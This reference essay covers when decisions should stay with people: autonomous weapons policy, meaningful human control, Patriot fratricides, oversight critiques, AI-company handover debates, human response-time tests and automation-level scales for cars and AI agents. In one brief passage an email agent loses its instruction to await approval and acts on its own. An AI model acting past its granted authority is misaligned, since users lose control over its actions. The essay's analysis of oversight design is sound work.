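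The directive lets a commander exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon, without requiring a person to approve each shot. Breaking Defense quotes Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official responsible for the policy, as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system." Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The exemptions include defences that intercept fast attacks on a staffed base while operators supervise, a description that fits much of what Patriot does.

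On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The 2023 wording may therefore be out of date. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the aim is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to object to the pace. Gallego argued that the existing procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, can be stopped and resist enemy manipulation, and that weakening them would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths.

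Companies have also tried to reserve decisions for people by contract, which works only while both sides accept the terms. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February and March 2026.

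A further difficulty is how to define a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, whatever carries the explosive. The reasoning resembles that of the SCHUFA judgment. If a program's target list determines whom a force attacks, rules that cover only the drone do not cover that decision.

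### The UN talks and nuclear launch

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block the mandate. The conference instead asked a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the text exists.

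The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

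Governments have been more willing to reserve the decision entirely for people when it concerns nuclear weapons. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly committed to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither declaration. Both are political statements, and neither includes a way to verify compliance.

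The 2022 text covers more than the US–Chinese one because it includes *informing* the decision. A president with sole authority to order a launch has little control over the decision if they act on a false warning that no person has checked.

### What makes human control meaningful

Campaigners and diplomats used the phrase "meaningful human control" for years without agreeing on a definition. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on a philosophical theory of when people control their own actions, and proposed two conditions that a system made up of people and machines has to meet:

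- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts of its surroundings that bear on those reasons. If its commanders want to spare civilians, its behaviour has to change when civilians are present.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person is also in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

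Neither condition requires a person to approve an action at the moment it happens. A machine that acts without approval can be under meaningful control if it responds reliably to the right reasons and someone who understands it has chosen to use it in that setting. Approving every shot does not guarantee meaningful control, because the machine may have shown the person the wrong thing.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

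Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. One was a Tornado. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they had to cover the many types available worldwide. The crew's training focused on recognising generic threats, reacting quickly and trusting the system, and gave less attention to spotting false alarms. The ministry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

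Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked on Pentagon autonomy policy, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). A false missile track appeared on the unit's screens, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers brought to readiness as a precaution. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready.

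Both cases fail the tracking condition. The commanders wanted to stop enemy missiles without killing their own side. In the Tornado case, the system responded to the shape of the flight path but could not respond to the fact that the aircraft was friendly. The failure in the Hornet case is more direct, because the officer gave an order to prepare to fire and the system processed it as permission to fire.

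Tracing is harder to judge because the relevant knowledge was probably spread among several people. The battery crew that fired on the Tornado knew they were responsible for the shot, but they had little way of knowing how easily the computer could mistake an aircraft for a missile. The engineers who wrote the criteria could know that, but not that this battery would operate without its communications links, which commanders could know. If no one person could have put these facts together, the tracing condition is not met, even though every shot has a chain of command behind it.

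The conditions in which Patriot operated mattered as much as the system itself. In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. The panel considered Patriot's largely automatic operating method suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. In a war with many missiles and few aircraft, the same automatic mode might have satisfied both conditions.

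The definition sets no threshold for how responsive a system must be, and it does not settle whose reasons count if designers and commanders want different things. It also serves some grounds for reserving decisions for people better than others. For example, an automated benefits system could track the legislature's reasons and have a well-informed official responsible for it, yet never give a claimant a hearing.

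### When speed makes the reservation costly or empty

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, argues that keeping a person at the decision step can be both a safeguard and "a structural disadvantage". Its main example is defence against hacking. The Zero Day Clock, a tracker that security researchers maintain, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. A defender who waits for a person to review an AI's fix may lose to an attacker who acts without such a review.

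The article also argues that reviewers who cannot keep up oversee decisions in name only. It cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* and Local Call that Israeli operators in Gaza, under pressure to strike quickly, approved targets from an AI system called Lavender that they could not meaningfully check. The Israeli military has disputed that account. In another example, which involves no AI, Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and hired Americans as "digital escorts" to enter the changes for them. The escorts often did not understand what they were entering, so their presence satisfied the rule without providing the intended protection.

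These are arguments against pretending that people review decisions, and the article does not propose removing people everywhere. It recommends that an organisation either slow the system or narrow its task so that people can really review its decisions, or admit that the machine decides and design the controls for that. It also distinguishes patching an isolated computer from a lethal strike, since people can reverse only the patch.

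Defenders of reserved decisions can add that speed is not always an advantage. In the Tornado case, a slower decision would probably have saved the aircraft. The time available also depends partly on design. For example, a state whose nuclear forces can survive an attack does not need to launch within minutes of a warning. But in some settings an adversary can force quick decisions, and the cyber figures suggest that network defence is one of them. The four grounds give little reason to insist that a person decide on each patch there.

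### Green's objection to mandated oversight

Ben Green raises a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies from around the world and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require the human contribution to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms, but the research Green reviews suggests that they mostly cannot, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart.

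Green also argues that such policies can do harm. They lead people to expect that an official will catch mistakes, which makes it acceptable for a government to adopt an algorithm that is inaccurate or that it should not use at all. The vendor and the agency can then blame a front-line official. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and show evidence that its planned oversight works. Under this proposal, the public could also review the agency's case and approve or reject it before adoption.

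This is a strong criticism of oversight as a way to catch errors, and the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled support it. Adding a person to an AI that outperformed people usually made the results worse. The criticism is weaker when the reason for keeping a person is something other than accuracy. A claimant who appears before an official with the power to change a decision has been heard, whether or not officials improve decisions on average. Public review before a system is adopted cannot replace that hearing, because it happens before the claimant's case exists.

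The reply works only if the official has time and power. If appeals officers almost never change a result, Green's objection applies again, and the hearing helps make a bad system look acceptable. An organisation that reserves a decision for people should therefore record how often reviewers disagree with the machine, what happens when they do, and whether they were right.

### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

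In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should keep once AI far exceeds human intelligence. In the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

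Rivals objected publicly without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the expectation of a handover "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who expects a handover welcomes it.

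Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The same month, he argued that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

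Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him as writing that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". Amodei distinguished governing from completing a task. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, but had mixed views on AI driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting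 humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that the reply did not address the earlier remarks.

The two sides hold similar views on government. Castro notes that Altman, too, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Amodei's appeal to legitimacy is an argument of principle, so it would still apply if AI improved. The earlier remarks about safety-critical work treat the choice mainly as a question of performance, which is consistent with what he wrote in November about driving a car. Autonomous weapons are harder to place on either side of the line, because a strike is a task that kills people, and many governments want binding limits on who may decide it.

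The line between doing tasks and governing also blurs as systems take on more tasks. A welfare agency could automate its calculations, then its eligibility decisions, then its appeals and the drafting of its rules, without anyone voting to let a machine govern. Applying the four grounds would stop this sequence early. None of them requires a person to calculate a payment, but a claimant has a right to be heard on appeal, and only people with a mandate may make the rules.

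## Working out whether a person has time to understand and decide

Reserving a decision for a person does no good if the person cannot make it in time. Before giving anyone authority over a decision, a designer should check that

notice + understand + decide + act + margin < time available

The first four terms make up the time required. The margin covers slow days and mistakes in the estimates.

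### The time test

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, counts the time available from when the control room shows operators that something is wrong, which may be later than the fault itself. The time ends at the last moment when a safety system can start and still make the plant safe. Suppose a cooling-water tank begins to leak, and the plant will be in danger 100 minutes later. If the alarm sounds after 10 minutes and the backup pump needs 10 minutes to restore the level, the operators have 80 minutes.

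Engineers can calculate the time available from the physics of the plant. To estimate the time required, they have to analyse the task, run simulations or watch people do it. ONR wants the estimate to include the time people spend finishing what they were doing and making sense of a burst of alarms.

A fast decision works the same way. A car is driving itself at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, when its sensors detect a stationary obstacle 200 metres ahead and it alerts the driver to take over. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 75 metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking within 125 metres, which the car covers in 4.2 seconds.

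| | Leaking tank | Obstacle on a motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 min | 0.5 s |
| Understand | 20 min | 1.0 s |
| Decide | 5 min | 0.5 s |
| Act | 8 min | 0.7 s |
| Margin | 15 min | 1.0 s |
| **Total** | **50 min** | **3.7 s** |
| **Time available** | **80 min** | **4.2 s** |

The stage times are invented, though the driver's total of 2.7 seconds, before the margin is added, is close to the average in experiments. Both decisions pass, but the car result is less safe than it looks because the car figures are for an average driver, while the tank figures are for a slow crew.

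### The limit in continuous control

Some control requires a series of corrections rather than a single decision. For example, someone balancing a broom on their palm makes a small correction, sees the effect and corrects again. Whether this works depends on how fast errors grow and how long each correction is delayed.

Call the error *x*, and suppose that if nobody intervenes it grows at a rate λ, so that it multiplies by about 2.7 every 1/λ seconds. The person pushes back in proportion to the error, with strength *k*, but responds to the error as it was τ seconds ago. The error then changes at the rate

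d*x*/d*t* = λ*x*(*t*) − *k x*(*t* − τ)

1. The push has to be strong enough. If *k* is less than λ, the error grows faster than the person removes it.
2. The push also has to be weak enough. Each correction answers an old error, so a strong push continues after the error has gone and drives the system too far the other way. Beyond some strength, each swing is larger than the last.
3. On the border between shrinking and growing swings, the error follows a steady wave, cos(ω*t*). Putting this wave into the equation gives λ = *k* cos(ωτ) and ω = *k* sin(ωτ). Dividing the second by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ω/λ, or tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(λτ).
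4. At the first such border, ωτ lies between 0 and π/2. The tangent of an angle in that range is always larger than the angle, so the left side is more than 1, and λτ must be less than 1.

If λτ is 1 or more, any push strong enough to hold the error is also strong enough to overshoot. The range of workable pushes narrows gradually as λτ approaches 1. When λτ is 0.5, the push can be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 times λ, but when λτ is 0.9, it has to be between 1 and 1.17 times λ. For real people the limit is only about 1, because they can do slightly better by anticipating where the error is heading, and they do worse when they are tired or imprecise.

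Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, based an experiment on this limit. The operator had to steady a system of the kind the equation describes while the apparatus made it increasingly unstable, until the operator lost control. The instability at that point depended mainly on the operator's effective time delay, as the theory predicts.

Cummings puts the delay from human nerves and muscles at half a second. With that delay, the error growth rate λ cannot exceed about 2 per second, so a person cannot control errors that double in less than about 0.35 seconds, however hard they concentrate. A computer with a total delay of a hundredth of a second, including its sensors and motors, could in principle control errors that grow 50 times faster.

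This is why engineers gave fast stabilisation to machines and could leave slower goals to people. If an aircraft's distance from its intended route grows at a rate of 0.1 per minute and the pilot takes one minute to respond, the growth rate times the response time, λτ, is only 0.1.

### How long drivers take

Once a machine does the steering, the person's job is to watch it and occasionally take over. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. They measured take-over time from the car's request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies produced 520 average times under various conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45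 seconds. The standard deviation describes differences between experimental conditions, so it does not show how much individual drivers vary.

Much of the range in takeover times reflects how long drivers had. In one experiment, participants braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, participants with a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds to take over. Drivers who are not in a hurry check their mirrors and adjust their seats first, so a long takeover time does not prove that they could not have reacted faster. Some studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard, so a short takeover time does not prove that a driver understood the situation.

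Other conditions changed the average too:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert only | −1.41 s |

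The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers improve on a second attempt, which is a reason to distrust experiments that put the same driver through many takeovers, since a real emergency is usually the driver's first. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

Slow responders cause the crashes, so the spread of response times matters more than the average. Conditions with longer average times also tended to have wider spreads, with a correlation of 0.82. The averages exclude drivers who never responded, so they make responses look faster than they were.

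In the motorway example, suppose drivers' response times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds. About one driver in eight would then start braking too late, and one in 20 would need more than 5.3 seconds. The average driver with a phone in hand would need about 4.0 seconds, leaving almost no margin.

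Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe amount of time. They would prefer engineers to give drivers more time, through longer-range sensors or vehicles that warn each other. In the example, if the sensors detected the obstacle at 300 metres, the driver would have 7.5 seconds, and only about one driver in 100 would be late.

### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

Another way to give the driver more time is to require the car to keep driving until the driver is ready. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. It covers roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

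When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand", a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and it must intensify the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system stops the car. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand starts before beginning that manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough that the car would stop before the exit if the driver did nothing.

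At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. The system has to handle whatever happens on that stretch, including sudden obstacles that require braking, so the regulation does not rely on the driver to pass a test like the one in the motorway example. Zhang and colleagues cite one earlier review that described 10 seconds as adequate and another that described anything under 7 seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver.

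Neither figure helps if the driver is asleep, so the regulation requires the system to keep checking for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it hasn't detected at least two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it warns the driver. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the system must issue a transition demand.

### Thirty minutes in nuclear power

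Nuclear regulators allow people much longer. Under ONR's principles, safety systems should start automatically if a fault could become dangerous in less than about 30 minutes, and the plant should then stay safe for about 30 minutes without human help. The safety analysis therefore can't rely on operators doing anything in that period.

The operators may still start a safety system before the automatic signal does, or try to restore one that has failed. But the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it.

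The 30-minute period is based on the reasoning that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed, facing many alarms and not yet sure what is happening. ONR's guide makes clear that the figure does not come from measurements of how long operators need. A fixed period makes designers build safety systems large enough to cope without operators. Western European regulators use the same figure but count from the start of the fault instead of the alarm. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

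The American Nuclear Society (ANS) took a more graded approach. ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set minimum times for deciding whether an operator may perform a safety action or an automatic system has to. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, give the figures from the 1994 edition, known as ANSI/ANS-58.8. They rest on simulator measurements and use a 95% level, so that they allow for slow crews. Here *n* is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch:

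| Expected frequency per reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + *n* | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + *n* | 14 |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 | 5 + *n* | 26 |

Operators get four times as long to diagnose the rarest events as the most common ones, presumably because they are less likely to recognise the rare ones.

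Lee and colleagues apply the table to a break in the letdown line, a pipe that takes coolant out of the reactor's cooling circuit. Korean plants class this break as fairly frequent, for which the table gives 7 minutes, but their safety analyses assumed 30. The American design on which those plants are based classes the same break as infrequent, which gives 14 minutes, but the US regulator accepted operator action after 10.

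Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean power-plant engineering company, consider 30 minutes too cautious. Assuming a later response makes the calculated consequences worse and reduces the calculated safety margin. They concede that someone would first have to check whether the American times fit Korean plants. That check matters more than the choice of table. The current American standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to validate the times and keep track of them.

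*Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, points out that a single figure for the time required or the time available can hide the risk from differences between crews and between plant conditions. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, funded the laboratory to study how to estimate both times as ranges. An analyst can use the ranges to calculate the probability that the time required will exceed the time available.

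Suppose that crews need an average of 20 minutes and have an average of 30, and that the two times are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. Crews will be late in about 1 of every 100 events. If the standard deviation of the time they need is 6 minutes instead, they will be late in about 1 of every 15, although neither average has changed.

### Why complex systems take longer to understand

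Complexity mostly lengthens the second stage, understanding. Even for a simple, practised choice, reaction time rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of equally likely options doubles, a pattern psychologists call Hick's law.

Diagnosis is harder, because the number of possible explanations can double with each added part. Ten parts that each either work or fail have 1,024 combinations, and 45 pairs that might affect each other. Twenty parts have over a million combinations and 190 pairs. Operators learn the common patterns in training, so they don't check every possibility. They have trouble when a fault doesn't match a pattern they know.

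ONR makes the same distinction. It insists on the 30 minutes for power reactors, citing the difficulty of diagnosing faults in them, and lets simpler facilities argue for less. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already paying attention to the load, and the right response is always to stop the crane.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument about such systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which drew heavily on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have a serious accident however careful its staff are, and he called such accidents "normal" for that reason. Complex interactions allow separate failures to combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances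 to pause or substitute something else.

Complex interactions increase the time a person needs to understand and decide, while tight coupling reduces the time available. They also call for opposite kinds of organisation, because complex failures need people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling needs people to obey immediately, as rehearsed. Adding safety devices does not necessarily help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

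At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. It took them more than two hours to find and stop the leak.

The operators had two hours, far more than the 30 minutes that regulators now allow, but they misunderstood the state of the plant until someone looked at the evidence differently. ONR warns inspectors that the time available is never the only influence on how people perform and may not be the main one. The test can therefore rule a person out of a decision, but passing it does not prove that the person will decide well.

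Critics of Perrow point to organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which seem to be both complex and tightly coupled but rarely have serious accidents. Researchers who study them credit constant training, overlapping checks and the freedom of junior staff to halt an operation. Perrow's theory is also difficult to test, because complexity and coupling are hard to measure before an accident. Even so, designers can use the theory. They can simplify a system so that people understand it sooner, or add slack so that people have more time to decide.

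### Cyber defence

Attackers have left network defenders with much less time to understand a threat and decide how to respond. According to the Zero Day Clock, a tracker cited in The Cipher Brief article, the average time from the disclosure of a vulnerability to the first attack is already less than a day. The tracker projected that this would fall below an hour by the end of 2026 and below a minute by 2028.

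AI can also find flaws and write patches for defenders, which shortens the time they need to notice and understand a problem. But many organisations then send the patch to a person for review, so the whole process runs at what the article calls "augmented human speed".

Suppose that reviewing, testing and installing a patch takes four hours. When defenders had a month, the review made almost no difference. A day is still six times as long as they need, but they cannot finish in an hour. Meeting the deadline is harder when there are many patches. The article reports that Anthropic's researchers used Claude to find more than 500 high-severity flaws in widely used open-source software. If a company had to review 500 patches within a day and each review took an hour, it would need 21 people working 24 hours straight.

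The tracker's figures measure the time until the first attack anywhere, so most organisations probably have longer. Defenders also gain time when they find a flaw before its disclosure, which AI helps them do. But some attacks come faster than the average. The figures can include only flaws that someone exploited, and the projections extend a short trend. They are still good enough to show that a company cannot count on having time for a person to approve every urgent patch to a system that faces the internet. They are less useful for slower decisions, such as whether to replace that system.

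### Choosing an arrangement from the two times

Dividing the time available by the time required gives a rough guide to how closely a person can control a decision. The time required should be how long a slow but competent person would take, such as someone slower than 19 out of 20 colleagues. If the machine can keep things safe while the person decides, as a lane-keeping system does, that period counts as time available.

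A veto also works only if the person can still stop or undo the action. If law or principle reserves a decision for people and the ratio is below 1, setting limits in advance does not meet that requirement, so the organisation has to slow the process down or not use the machine for that decision. Continuous stabilising belongs in the bottom row once λτ approaches 1.

The table is this reference's own synthesis, and its cut-offs are judgements, not measurements. The driving examples use the spread of driver times assumed earlier.

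| Time available ÷ time required | Arrangement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | Prior approval: the machine waits until a person agrees | Leaking tank: 80 ÷ 35 minutes = 2.3. Patch with a day's warning: 24 ÷ 4 hours = 6 |
| 1 to 2 | Veto while running: the machine proceeds and a person can stop it or take over | Lane-keeping system asking for the driver: 10 ÷ 5.3 seconds = 1.9 |
| Less than 1 | Limits set in advance: people decide beforehand what the machine may do, and review it afterwards | Obstacle at 200 metres: 4.2 ÷ 5.3 seconds = 0.8. Patch with an hour's warning: 1 ÷ 4 hours = 0.25 |

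## Choosing how much authority to give the machine

Designers can give a decision to a machine even when people have time to make it. Operators with 80 minutes to deal with a leaking tank could let a machine start the backup pump, if it does so reliably. After the time test, the designer therefore has to choose how much authority to give the machine over each function. Engineers have described these choices on numbered scales since 1978.

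### Ten levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the first widely used scale for people who control undersea vehicles from a distance. Engineers usually quote the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person still does |
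|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Finds the options, chooses and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Chooses from the shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts it or looks for another |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Objects in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Reviews the action afterwards |
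| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Has to know when to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Sees what the computer reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

At levels 2 to 4, the person still chooses, but from a list that shrinks at each level, and may never think of an option the computer left off. If the person doesn't respond, a level 5 machine waits, but a level 6 machine acts. From level 7 on, the person learns of an action afterwards, if at all. Summer Yue asked for level 5 when she told her email agent to wait for her approval. Once the agent lost that instruction, it worked at level 7 or above.

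MITRE, a US research organisation, reports that the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener (1987) identified workload and fatigue as the main problems without automation, and boredom, complacency and loss of skill as the main problems with full automation. VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* predicts that most agents will work between these extremes, by suggesting actions, waiting for approval or allowing time for a veto.

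### A level for each stage

A single number does not fit a machine that does some parts of a decision and leaves others to people. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four stages, each with its own level. One possible design for the leaking tank looks like this:

| Stage | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Measure the water level | Machine |
| Analysing it | Estimate when the tank will run too low | Machine |
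| Deciding | Choose between isolating the leak and starting the backup pump | Machine suggests, operator chooses |
| Acting | Move the valves and start the pump | Machine, once the operator has chosen |

The design is highly automated at every stage except deciding, which no single number would show.

The stages matter because automating some of them may do more harm than automating others when the machine fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises an earlier analysis of 18 experiments by some of the same researchers. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed, and they were less aware of what was going on (their "situation awareness"). The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was greatest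 when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. On that evidence, a designer who worries about the machine failing should keep the operator involved in deciding, as in the tank design. But most of the participants were students, which became the main objection.

### Levels for cars

SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, publishes the scale that the public knows best:

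| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly, at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions | May look away, but takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives in set conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if necessary | Need not respond |
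| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Need not respond |

The lane-keeping systems that UN Regulation 157 covers are level 3. The biggest change for the driver comes between levels 2 and 3, because at level 3 they can stop watching the road. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues advised against giving people the kind of monitoring job that drivers have at level 2.

A car with a higher SAE level is not necessarily safer or more capable. A level 4 shuttle that runs along one street may handle far fewer situations than a level 2 car with an attentive driver. David Kaber, an engineer who has worked on levels of automation since the 1990s, writes in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019) that the SAE levels do not address safety. According to EE World, an electronics trade publication, Kaber would involve the person more at level 3, both in navigation and in monitoring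 the road and the system.

### Levels for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name each level after the user's role. Their running example is an agent that helps to research and write a report on the use of generative AI in the United States:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages on request | Runs the whole project |
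| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the agent's work or takes it over |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent or requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or plans a consequential action | Approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything | Reads the logs or uses an emergency off switch |

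To settle the report's format, a level 3 agent asks what the user needs from the report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. As of June 2025, Feng and colleagues placed OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator at level 2 and the coding agent Devin at level 4.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can build a version at each of the five levels with the same model and tools, or let users choose the level, as makers of coding agents often do. They see a case for level 5 mainly in sealed test environments, or where people's input demonstrably makes the result worse.

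They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it on a set of tasks with no help, then gradually add human involvement until it passed. This test does not fit the argument well because it measures how little help an agent *needs*, so a very capable agent designed to consult the user at every step could still come out at level 5.

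### What a system can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) address this problem with two scales in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They work for ExxonMobil, which needed a way to review many different agents.

| Level | What the system can do (C) | What it may do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or return a result when called | Carry out one bounded task when a person calls it |
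| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Advise, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools for a task that a person defines | Act under supervision, with approval or a way to reverse or limit the harm |
| 4 | Complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval at each step |
| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt | Decide and act under policies that people set beforehand |

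Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which sets the highest level of permission it can have. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they lower the level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system needs a redesign.

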